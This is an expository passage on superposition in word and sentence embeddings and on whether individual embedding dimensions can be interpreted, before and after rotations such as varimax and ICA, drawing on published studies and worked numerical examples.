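In a plane, a third direction has to overlap heavily with the first two. Hundreds of dimensions leave far more room. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random vector each of them averages $1/d$. The cosine between two random directions therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.058 for 300 dimensions and 0.036 for 768. Large cosines are very rare:

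$$P\left(|\cos|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With $d=300$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound is 2.7 in a million.

Now draw $N$ random directions. They form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs with a cosine above $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $N(N-1)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is below 1, some draws must contain no such pair at all. That holds up to about

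$$N\approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For a limit of 0.3, this gives roughly 850 directions in 300 dimensions and about 30 million in 768.

Drawing extra directions and discarding some of them gives a much larger set. Among 365,000 directions drawn at random in 300 dimensions, on average at most about 182,000 pairs have a cosine above 0.3. Discarding one direction from each of these pairs leaves about 182,000 directions whose cosines with each other are all 0.3 or less, which is nearly one for every word in the Wikipedia vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg used.

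The overlap can't disappear entirely, however. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the Welch–Rankin bound states that the largest cosine, ignoring signs, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

This bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, so no arrangement can improve on the colour triangle. It is 0.057 for 10,000 directions in 300 dimensions.

### Few concepts at a time

When $k$ concepts are active in an item, their small overlaps with an absent concept add up to a reading with a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Suppose an embedding stores 10,000 concepts along random directions in 300 dimensions, and a program counts a concept as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. With three active concepts, the typical reading for an absent concept is 0.1, and the expected number of false alarms is about 0.003. With ten active concepts, the typical reading rises to 0.18,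 and the expected number of false alarms rises to about 30.

So the number of concepts active at once matters much more than the total number stored. Superposition is practical if activity is sparse, meaning each item involves only a few concepts. This is plausible for language, since most words have nothing to do with opera or car suspension.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits of this kind for a decoder that takes inner products with all $n$ directions, subtracts a constant from each and applies a ReLU. Each concept is either present or absent. If the active concepts are chosen at random and the directions are suitably spread out, the decoder almost always identifies them correctly as long as there are at most on the order of $d/\log n$ of them. If it has to work for every possible selection, the guarantee covers only on the order of $\sqrt d$ active concepts. These theorems assume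 well-chosen directions and don't establish whether training would find them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with very small networks. They generated artificial items, each a list $x$ of features (their term for concepts), most of them zero. The network compresses the list to a few numbers and then rebuilds it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

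Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and $b$ acts as the threshold. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error, which gives more weight to the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When all features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. The features in a pair share one axis, one on the positive side and one on the negative, so the network cannot represent both at once. At 90%, the network stored all five features as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so some of the interference is now positive and $b$ has to be negative to remove it.

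Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. In a linear network, every overlap between features adds to the error. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless as long as only one feature is active.

Sparsity favors sharing space over dropping features, because a dropped feature causes an error every time it is active, while sharing space causes most of its error when two features are active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, any two given features are active together only 0.01% of the time. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, find the same contrast in larger toy networks, where the error from dropped features grows in proportion to the number of active features and the error from stored features grows roughly with the square of that number.

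Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow networks split the features into two groups, one stored properly and the other hardly at all, and even these networks stored more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, so did the number of stored features, until the network stored all of them. With $n$ features, of which $E$ are active at once, this happens at a width proportional to

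$$E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

Here the expression comes to about 265, although the theory does not specify a constant factor. The same formula appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. When some features were more frequent than others, the networks dropped the rare ones first. If real embeddings behave the same way, a concept that is rare in the corpus may be missing, even when the embedding stores far more concepts than it has dimensions.

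### Word senses and other evidence from real embeddings

In a toy model, researchers know which features exist because they put them there. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that they can also count the features the network stores per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared entries of $W$ by the number of dimensions. A trained embedding has no such $W$ and no list of concepts. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition can also occur in word embeddings, but that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The geometry and the recovery limits are proved, and the toy models show that training can produce superposition, but the claim that real embeddings use it is inferred from indirect evidence.

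Some of the best evidence comes from ambiguous words. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but word2vec and GloVe give it only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, imagine that somebody labels every occurrence in the corpus with its sense and trains a separate vector for each. If the two senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, they prove that the original vector is approximately

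$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie}_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie}_2}$$

The proof assumes a simple model of how text arises, in which each short stretch has a topic vector and words whose vectors are close to it are more likely to appear. Under this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. The average context of "tie" mixes its clothing and sporting contexts in proportion to how often each occurs, so the word's vector is a mixture too.

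Real text doesn't follow the model exactly, so Arora and colleagues tested the prediction. They merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, trained vectors for these, and compared the vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

For genuinely ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. With three random directions in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1. The sense vectors of another word would be a fairer baseline, and would probably score above 0.1 because word vectors tend to share some common directions.

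Arora and colleagues searched for a set of directions, which they call atoms, such that every word vector is roughly a combination of at most five. About 2,000 atoms worked best in an embedding with 300 dimensions. The atoms are therefore crowded, because at most 300 directions can all be at right angles to each other. A sum of senses in one word's vector does not by itself imply crowding, since the senses of "tie" could all be at right angles. For "tie", they found atoms close to "trousers" and "blouse", to "scoreline" and "goalless", and to "wires" and "cables", as well as a mistaken one close to "soprano". The atoms for "spring" included ones for flowers, creeks and car suspension.

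The method returns as many atoms as the user requests, so getting 2,000 atoms does not prove there are 2,000 concepts. But runs from different random starts found largely the same directions, which would be unlikely if they were arbitrary. About 100 atoms seemed meaningless. When a word was allowed more than five atoms, the extra ones were often spurious because their contributions were too small to distinguish from noise, as one would expect if the directions overlap.

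Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, found similar structure in a modern model for searching text passages. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 times as many code entries as the embedding has dimensions, with about 32 entries active per passage. They then had a language model describe what each entry responds to. Given only the descriptions and strengths of a passage's active entries, people picked the right passage from ten candidates 94% of the time.

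Rebuilding the embeddings lost some information, since a standard search score fell from 0.411 to 0.328 when Park and colleagues used the rebuilt versions. An autoencoder can also split one concept across several entries, so there may be fewer concepts than entries. Still, the autoencoder results and the atoms together make it likely that real embeddings have more meaningful directions than dimensions.

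### What survives when half the dimensions go

Deleting dimensions often does no serious damage, which is surprising if embeddings are so crowded. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text embedding models on 14 retrieval tasks (finding relevant documents) and 12 classification tasks. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained after they deleted a random half of the dimensions, averaged over ten draws.

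| Model | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 97.8 |

Takeshita and colleagues considered three explanations for the result: that the vectors occupy only a narrow cone, that the dimensions are correlated, and that a few outlier dimensions dominate. None of these accounted for it. They did find many dimensions whose removal improves the score, such as 430 of the 1,024 in E5-large on classification, and suggest that random deletion removes helpful and harmful dimensions together. But each of those removals changes a score of 0.714 by less than 0.001, so many of the "harmful" dimensions may make no difference.

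A distributed representation would explain most of this tolerance even if the embedding is crowded. If every dimension stood for one concept, deleting half the dimensions would remove half the concepts. When each concept is spread over all the dimensions, its vector keeps about half its squared length and still points in a recognisable direction. If the vectors are spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, deleting a random 512 changes the cosine between two unrelated texts by only about 0.03.

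Crowding does get worse with fewer dimensions. In the earlier example of 10,000 concepts with three active, going from 300 dimensions to 150 raises the expected number of false alarms from 0.003 to about 2. This would hardly affect a classifier that depends on a single concept, but it would hurt performance on a task that depends on the exact set of active concepts.

Embeddings need more dimensions for some tasks than for others. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) studied models that receive a task instruction along with the text. One of these models, gte-Qwen2, has 3,584 dimensions. On classification, its first two dimensions scored 76.3, slightly more than all 1,024 dimensions of E5-large. On clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points when cut to 128 dimensions. On retrieval, it lost about 1.5 points at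 512 dimensions and kept getting worse as more were removed.

Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also stored each number with fewer bits. With 0.01% of the original storage, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. It kept 52.1% of its retrieval score with 0.1% of the storage, and 96.0% with 1%. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding is 114,688 bits, so 0.01% is about 11 bits, which is plenty to classify a review as favourable or not but far too little to tell thousands of documents apart. Kisako and colleagues got the best classification result by first fitting new axes to each dataset, so those 11 bits do not come from a few of the original dimensions.

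Average scores can also hide losses for individual items. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) compressed 200-dimensional word vectors and counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation and so should do less damage than random deletion. Skip-gram vectors kept an average of 59% of their neighbours at 100 dimensions and 28% at 32 dimensions. The corpus was small, and nearest neighbours are as strict a test here as in comparisons between training runs. The loss varied widely from word to word. Auditors of a shortened embedding should therefore check the words or texts of interest directly rather than rely on the average score.

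Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the final vector that a language model uses to predict the next word. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% correct to about 1%. Crowding may not be the only reason, because small errors accumulate over the many words of a worked solution. The apparent stability of scores on a reading test means little, because both models tested scored exactly 50.07 whichever half they lost. A model that never answers would get the same score, since 50.07% of the questions in that test have no answer.

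### Low intrinsic dimension

A different argument for redundancy relies on intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the points of a dataset lie. A crumpled sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room still has an intrinsic dimension of two. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated the intrinsic dimension of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts by comparing each embedding's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For the models that take instructions, the estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, although the embeddings had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. The estimates were lowest with instructions for clustering and highest with those for retrieval queries.

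An embedding with a low intrinsic dimension can still hold thousands of concepts, because the estimate is local. It counts the independent ways a point can vary among its close neighbours. In the colour example, suppose that each item contains only one of the three colours, in varying amounts. All the points then lie on three lines from the centre, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, even though there are three concepts in two dimensions. Similarly, if a text typically involves a few dozen concepts out of many thousands, we would expect an intrinsic dimension of about a few dozen. A low estimate is therefore compatible both with an embedding that has few concepts and with one that has many but only a few active at a time.

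### Matryoshka training

Some developers train embeddings so that users can shorten them. Matryoshka representation learning adds up the training error for several lengths, such as the first 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768 dimensions, so the first 64 have to work as an embedding on their own. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a code search tool in which 256 of 768 dimensions kept 99.9% of the search score, 64 kept 93.5% and 32 kept 83.9%.

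The special training contributes less to figures like the first of these than it seems to. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the Matryoshka objective. The ordinary models did as well or better in almost every comparison until about 80% of the dimensions had been removed. Matryoshka training clearly helped only beyond that point. The early coordinates of the Matryoshka models vary much more from text to text, which suggests that they carry more of the information.

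Matryoshka training also restricts how the embedding can be rotated. Mixing coordinate 10 with coordinate 700 would change what the first 64 coordinates contain, so only rotations within each block (1 to 64, 65 to 128, 129 to 256 and so on) leave the objective unchanged. For these five lengths, the number of free rotation parameters falls from 294,528 to 77,440.

The blocks differ in content. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that in three Matryoshka models, the early coordinates group texts by their place in a taxonomy better than the same number of shuffled coordinates or coordinates from the end. But the axes within a block are as arbitrary as before, and the first 64 coordinates can give even fewer concepts their own axis than the full embedding can.

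## Whether single dimensions can be read, before and after rotation

If an embedding's axes are arbitrary and its concepts are crowded, a single coordinate should mean little to a reader. Testing this requires a definition of a readable dimension. Under the usual definition, a dimension is readable if the words with the highest values in it share a theme, and that theme becomes its name.

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) looked at the top words of randomly chosen dimensions in 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. The top words of one dimension included "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". Those of another included "score", "two", "best", "three" and "four", which at least suggest numbers. They found only a few interpretable dimensions among the 300.

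### Finding the intruder

People easily see themes in random lists, so researchers prefer a test with right and wrong answers. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intrusion test for topic models, which sort the words of a corpus into topics, and other researchers adapted it to embeddings. The tester takes the top five words of a dimension and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the lower half of that dimension but in the top 10% of another. The second condition excludes words that might look odd only because they aren't prominent in any dimension. The tester then shuffles the six words and asks a person which one does not belong.

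In an example from Park and colleagues, the intruder "bigram" is easy to find among "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son". If the five words were instead "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic", most people would have to guess the intruder, and would be right about one time in six. An embedding counts as more readable when people find more of the intruders.

It is expensive to have people judge 300 dimensions for every variant of an embedding, so Park and colleagues replaced them with a formula:

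$$\text{distance ratio}=\frac{\text{average distance from the intruder to the top words}}{\text{average distance between the top words}}$$

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is as far from the top words as they are from each other. The skip-gram vectors scored 1.258 and the GloVe vectors 1.095, so most intruders would be hard to spot.

Şenel and colleagues object that such ratios are computed from the embedding itself, so they may not agree with human judgement. If an embedding wrongly placed "violin" next to "coffee", a dimension with both words at the top would still get a good score.

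### SEMCAT and the overlap score

Şenel and colleagues wanted a score based on human categories that needs no new human judgements. They started with word lists made for education and compiled SEMCAT, which sorts 6,559 words into 110 categories such as cooking, metals and geography. The average category has 91 words, and a word can belong to several categories. They trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia and kept the 50,000 most frequent words.

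For each dimension and category, they measured how far the values of the category's words differ from those of all other words. Averages alone can mislead. Job words average 0.38 in dimension 221 and 0.44 in dimension 57, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 in dimension 221 and −0.05 in dimension 57. Only dimension 57 sets jobs apart. A category can also stand out by being unusually tightly grouped. Şenel and colleagues therefore used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two bell curves is

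$$\frac14\ln\left(\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right)+\frac14\,\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the average and standard deviation of the values for the category's words, and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the same for the other words. The left-hand term increases as the two standard deviations move apart, and the right-hand term increases with the gap between the averages.

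But a large distance does not make a dimension readable. In dimension 133, car words average −0.08 and other words about −0.04, with standard deviations of 0.15 for car words and 0.35 for the rest. The distance is about 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.63 for any dimension and category, and nearly all of it comes from the difference in spread. A value of −0.08 makes a word only about 2.3 times as likely to be a car word. Since about 91 of the 50,000 words are car words, a word with that value is still almost certainly not one.

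Most categories were linked to many dimensions, and most dimensions to many categories, with some exceptions. Dimension 2 mainly tracked the sciences. Dimension 45 tracked housing, rooms and the sciences, while dimension 6 had weak traces of many categories. Math was concentrated in a few dimensions, whereas animals and tools were spread over many. A second GloVe run from a different random start gave nearly the same picture, apart from the order of the dimensions. With 33,000 combinations of dimension and category, arbitrary axes would also produce some close matches by chance.

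To score a whole embedding, Şenel and colleagues checked whether the words at either end of a dimension belong to a common category. For the top end of dimension $i$ and category $j$, the score is

$$100\times\frac{|S_j\cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j}$$

where $S_j$ is the set of the category's $n_j$ words and $V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)$ is the set of the $\lambda n_j$ words with the highest values. The number $\lambda$ sets how strict the test is. With $\lambda=5$ and a category of 91 words, one looks at the top 455 words. If 20 of the 91 are among them, the score is 22. A dimension's score is its best result over both ends and all 110 categories, and the embedding's score is the average over its dimensions.

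With $\lambda=5$, GloVe scored 12.0 and random vectors 5.1. Random vectors score above zero because the method takes the highest of 220 results for each dimension. GloVe's score is more than twice the random one, so its dimensions carry some trace of human categories, although Şenel and colleagues call the score close to random. In an average dimension, even the best-matching category has only 12% of its words near one end. A space they built with one dimension per SEMCAT category scored 71.3, which is more of an upper limit than a fair comparison because they used the same categories to build and score it.

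Ficsor and Berend, in *Interpreting word embeddings using a distribution agnostic approach employing Hellinger distance*, criticise both measures. The distance formula assumes that the values in each dimension follow a bell curve, but only 183 of the 300 dimensions in a widely used set of pretrained GloVe vectors passed a test for this. They also argue that taking the best category for each dimension overstates how readable it is. Instead, they find the dimension where each category stands out most and average the overlap scores from those dimensions. GloVe scored 10.4 on this version with $\lambda=5$, so the conclusion hardly changes.

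### Single dimensions in sentence embeddings

In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) are more optimistic about the dimensions of three transformers, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine linguistic properties, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. They represented each sentence by the average of the vectors of its words or word fragments.

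Each dimension then received an importance score between 0 and 1 for each property. Of that score, 60% came from a statistical test of whether the dimension's value shifts consistently from one sentence of a pair to the other. The rest came from how much information the value gives about which of the two sentences it belongs to, and from the dimension's weight in a classifier. In BERT, dimension 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, and 13 dimensions scored 0.8 or more. Dimension 180 scored 1.0 for the difference between "the" and "a".

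Karwa and Singh also trained classifiers on only the highest-ranked dimensions, adding one at a time. For most properties, fewer than 12 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of them. For factuality ("The car is red" against "The car could be red"), four were enough. Classifiers trained on the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions did far worse. In telling "the" from "a", their accuracy was 54%, compared with 95% for the full embedding. Karwa and Singh conclude that a small subset of dimensions holds most of the information about each property.

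But arbitrary axes would produce a similar contrast. Suppose a property varies along one randomly oriented direction in 768 dimensions. By chance, some coordinates have much larger weights in that direction than others. The 12 largest account for about 12% of its squared length, and the 100 smallest for about 0.1%. A classifier using the top 12 would therefore do far better than one using the bottom 100, even though no axis is special. Repeating the analysis on randomly rotated embeddings would show whether BERT's own axes do any better than random ones. They might, since BERT was trained with Adam, but Karwa and Singh do not report such a comparison.

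Labeling dimension 544 "negation" would also be a mistake, because the top 25 dimensions for negation also predicted polarity ("She passed the exam" against "She failed the exam") with 89.5% accuracy. A dimension can predict a property well without recording that property alone. The failure to find dimensions for synonymy is little evidence for or against their existence. As Karwa and Singh point out, the two sentences of a synonym pair come in no particular order, so there is no consistent shift to find.

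### Whether human categories are the right standard

All these tests count a dimension as readable only if it matches a concept people already have a name for. In *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, Gladkova and Drozd (2016) think this is the wrong standard. An embedding learns from a fixed and noisy corpus, in which people mention a man biting a dog more often than a dog biting a man, so even a perfect embedding is unlikely to encode the same concepts people have. They accept that dimensions are interpretable to some extent, but warn that researchers who look for the structures they expect may miss the ones that are there.

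Gladkova and Drozd plotted the GloVe vectors of ten felines, including "cat", "lion" and "lynx", next to those of ten random words. The felines had similar values in many dimensions. They infer that the embedding has hundreds of features relevant to felines, more than any dictionary lists, and that some may have no name in any language. One feature might reflect words such as "jump", "stretch", "hunt" and "purr".

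The plot is weak evidence for this, because words whose vectors lie close together have similar values in every coordinate, whichever axes are used. A single "feline" direction at an angle to the axes would produce the same plot as hundreds of separate feline features.

The broader objection is still a serious one, and Şenel and colleagues accept part of it. Citing Gladkova and Drozd, they agree that embeddings miss some relationships that people expect and form others that people don't. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that only categories made by people can show whether a person could interpret an embedding, because its own clusters may make no sense to people. Comparing the embedding's clusters with these categories also shows which human concepts it has failed to pick up.

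The right standard depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether an embedding records gender or race starts from categories people have already named, so the human standard is appropriate. Someone who wants to know what an embedding contains in general can't treat a low SEMCAT score as proof that its dimensions are meaningless, because SEMCAT covers only 110 of the categories people might use. Word intrusion is less restricted, because people can recognise themes that no one has listed in advance.

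### Rotating towards simple structure

Rotation leaves all inner products unchanged, so one can look for more readable axes without losing anything. Psychologists have done this for decades in factor analysis. They ask many people the same questions and compute a few underlying factors from the answers. Like the dimensions of an embedding, these factors come out in no particular orientation. Park and colleagues give an example with two factors and questions about engineering. Here are four of the questions, with their weights before and after rotation.

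| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for defining the problem? | 0.759 | −0.389 | 0.830 | 0.153 |
| Prepared for thinking up solutions? | 0.784 | −0.392 | 0.861 | 0.157 |
| Finds engineering topics interesting? | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.194 | 0.793 |
| Fascinated by engineering? | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.158 | 0.906 |

Before rotation, all four questions have large weights on factor 1. After a rotation of about 37 degrees, factor 1 measures problem-solving and factor 2 measures interest. Psychologists call this pattern, with a few large weights and many small ones, "simple structure".

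Park and colleagues applied the same method to word vectors, with words in place of questions. They looked for the rotation that minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_i\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ in dimension $j$ after rotation. The left-hand sum is large if words have large values in several dimensions at once, and the right-hand sum is large if dimensions have large values for many words at once. The number $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two. Setting it to 0 gives a method known as quartimax, and setting it to 1 gives factor parsimony. Varimax and parsimax lie in between, although with 306,491 words and 300 dimensions their values of $\kappa$ are only about 0.000003 and 0.001.

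| Distance ratio | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |

The top words of randomly chosen dimensions also look much more coherent after rotation. One dimension has "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and another has "paintings", "portraits", "painting", "drawings" and "painter". A third has a grammatical theme, with "that", "which", "when", "where" and "but". Scores on word similarity and analogies stayed exactly the same, as they must under rotation.

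Park and colleagues also tried transformations that let the new axes be correlated. Unlike true rotations, these change the cosines. The correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to as much as 0.422, but accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65% to about 62%, and the dimensions were less readable than with true rotations.

Simple structure isn't always readable. In the toy embedding of king, queen, man and woman, the quartimax sum is 4 with the royalty and gender axes and 1 after the 45-degree turn that made the columns unreadable. Quartimax minimizes this sum, so it would select the unreadable columns. This happens because half of the words are royal and need large values in both readable columns. With more than four commoners for every royal, the readable axes would have the smaller sum. The method depends on most concepts being absent from most words, the same sparsity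 that makes superposition possible.

### A total that rotation cannot change

One result seems to rule out any overall gain from rotation. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, measures the interpretability of dimension $k$ as

$$\text{interp}_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

where $W_{ik}$ is the value of word $i$ in dimension $k$ and $w_i$ is the word's whole vector. The sum is large if similar words have similar values in the dimension. It equals the $k$-th diagonal entry of the matrix $(W^\top W)^2$. The total over all dimensions is therefore the trace of that matrix, and a rotation never changes a trace.

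In the toy embedding, gender scores 16 and royalty 4. After the 45-degree turn, the two columns score 10 each, so the total is still 20. Rotation can only move interpretability, in this sense, from one dimension to another. SVD concentrates it as far as possible. Its first component has the highest score of any direction, and each later component has the highest score of any direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

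Şenel and colleagues cite Zobnin's theorem as proof that the total interpretability of an embedding is constant under rotation, and say that the distance ratio used by Park and colleagues is effectively proportional to Zobnin's measure. But parsimax raised the overall ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 by rotation alone, so the two measures can't be proportional. Zobnin's formula multiplies only two values from a column at a time, so its total depends only on inner products, which rotation preserves. The intrusion test and the distance ratio depend on the few words with the most extreme values, and rotation changes which words those are. Zobnin's theorem is correct, but it covers only one measure of interpretability, and by the intrusion standard a rotation can make an embedding more readable as a whole.

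Zobnin also found that SVD makes some dimensions more stable and easier to read. He trained two fastText models, a variant of skip-gram, on the Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words of each dimension across the two runs. After the SVD rotation, the leading components shared far more of these words than the original dimensions did. The leading components also had recognisable themes. In published Russian models, these included function words, foreign words, surnames, fairy-tale characters and Wikipedia discussion pages. The later components were less stable, because many directions vary by almost the same amount and SVD can't reliably separate them.

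### Independent component analysis

PCA, which is SVD on centred vectors, relies on variance. Variance is a poor guide to meaning because a nameable concept may not vary more than a mixture of several concepts. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution instead.

The first step is to whiten the embedding by subtracting the average, rotating to the PCA axes and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The words then have a variance of 1 in every direction, and no two directions at right angles are correlated. Further rotation doesn't change this, so variances and correlations can't be used to choose one set of axes over another.

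Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses a rotation using the fact that mixtures look more like a bell curve than their ingredients do. A single die is equally likely to show any number from one to six, but the total of ten dice is close to a bell curve. If an embedding's axes mix several independent concepts, the values on them should likewise be closer to a bell curve than the values of the concepts themselves. ICA therefore rotates the whitened vectors until the values on each axis are as far from a bell curve as possible.

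Whitening the toy embedding puts its four words at the corners of a square, with king at (1, 1), queen at (1, −1), man at (−1, 1) and woman at (−1, −1). On the royalty and gender axes, every value is 1 or −1, which gives a kurtosis of 1. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which gives a kurtosis of 2. ICA chooses the axes whose kurtosis is furthest from the bell curve's 3, so it picks royalty and gender. PCA would also find them in the original toy embedding, but only because gender varies more than royalty there. If the two varied equally, PCA could not distinguish these axes from rotated ones.

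ICA finds its axes in the shape of the cloud of word vectors, which turns with every rotation of the embedding. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training leaves the embedding's axes arbitrary. The whitening step loses no information, but unlike a pure rotation it stretches the space, which changes the cosines between words.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied the method to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. They named each axis after its top word, so the axis with "cars", "car" and "ferrari" near the top became [cars]. Most words have large values on only a few axes. "Ferrari" is roughly [cars] plus [italian], and "kurosawa", the film director, is [film] plus [japanese]. In a version of the intrusion test that uses distances, ICA did better than the alternatives:

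| Axes of the whitened vectors | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| Whitened with as little change to the axes as possible | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

These ratios are not directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues, who used a different corpus and did not whiten the vectors.

### The same axes in seven languages

If ICA finds axes that reflect structure in the data, separately trained embeddings should yield the same ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on a separate corpus. They ran ICA on each language separately, then used translated words to find the axes that correlated best across languages. Many axes matched clearly, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less well. They also found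 similar matches between fastText and BERT, and between word vectors and the embeddings of several image models.

By contrast, the raw dimensions matched poorly even between two runs of the same method on the same corpus. But Yamagiwa and colleagues overstate their result when they call the ICA axes nearly universal. Their plots show only the 100 best-matching axes out of 300, illustrated with the top five words of each. A stricter test translated English words into five European languages by finding the word with the most similar values on the matched axes. ICA got 19% right and PCA less than 1%, while a linear map trained on translated word pairs got 85%. With 50,000 candidate words, 19% is far above chance, so the axes have much in common across languages, but many of the details differ.

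The trained map had an advantage here because the original embeddings already had similar geometry across languages. When Yamagiwa and colleagues distorted each embedding with its own random rotation and stretching, ICA still scored 19%. The trained map fell to 55%, and a version restricted to rotations fell from 85% to 19%. ICA's result did not change because whitening undoes any stretching before ICA searches for axes.

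### A test for preferred axes in CLIP

ICA, like varimax, returns axes even for pure noise, and people may see themes in the top items on those axes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether there is any structure to find. CLIP is an OpenAI model that embeds images and texts in the same space.

Zhao and colleagues compare the data with randomised versions that have no preferred directions, which they make by giving each image's vector its own random rotation. This destroys the shape of the cloud of vectors and preserves only their lengths, whereas rotating all the vectors together would only turn the cloud. Before rotating, they equalise the variance in all directions, since otherwise a cloud that is longer in one direction would count as structured. They then compute two statistics for the real data and for many randomised versions.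 The first is how far the kurtosis departs from that of a bell curve, averaged over the axes, and the second is the highest varimax score that any rotation can reach.

For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, both statistics were far outside the range of the randomised versions. Zhao and colleagues also ran two controls, one with random numbers in place of embeddings and one with CLIP embeddings of images of random pixels. The p-values for the controls were between 0.55 and 0.81, so neither showed any structure. Plots of the photographs' embeddings show streaks running out from the centre, as expected if most images involve only a few concepts.

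They also prove that if the concepts vary independently and each has a kurtosis above 3, the rotation with the highest expected varimax score recovers them, except for their order and signs. A concept that is absent from most items and strong in a few has a high kurtosis, so the kurtosis condition is plausible for many concepts. Gender in the toy embedding has a kurtosis of only 1, and varimax picks the wrong axes there, as quartimax does.

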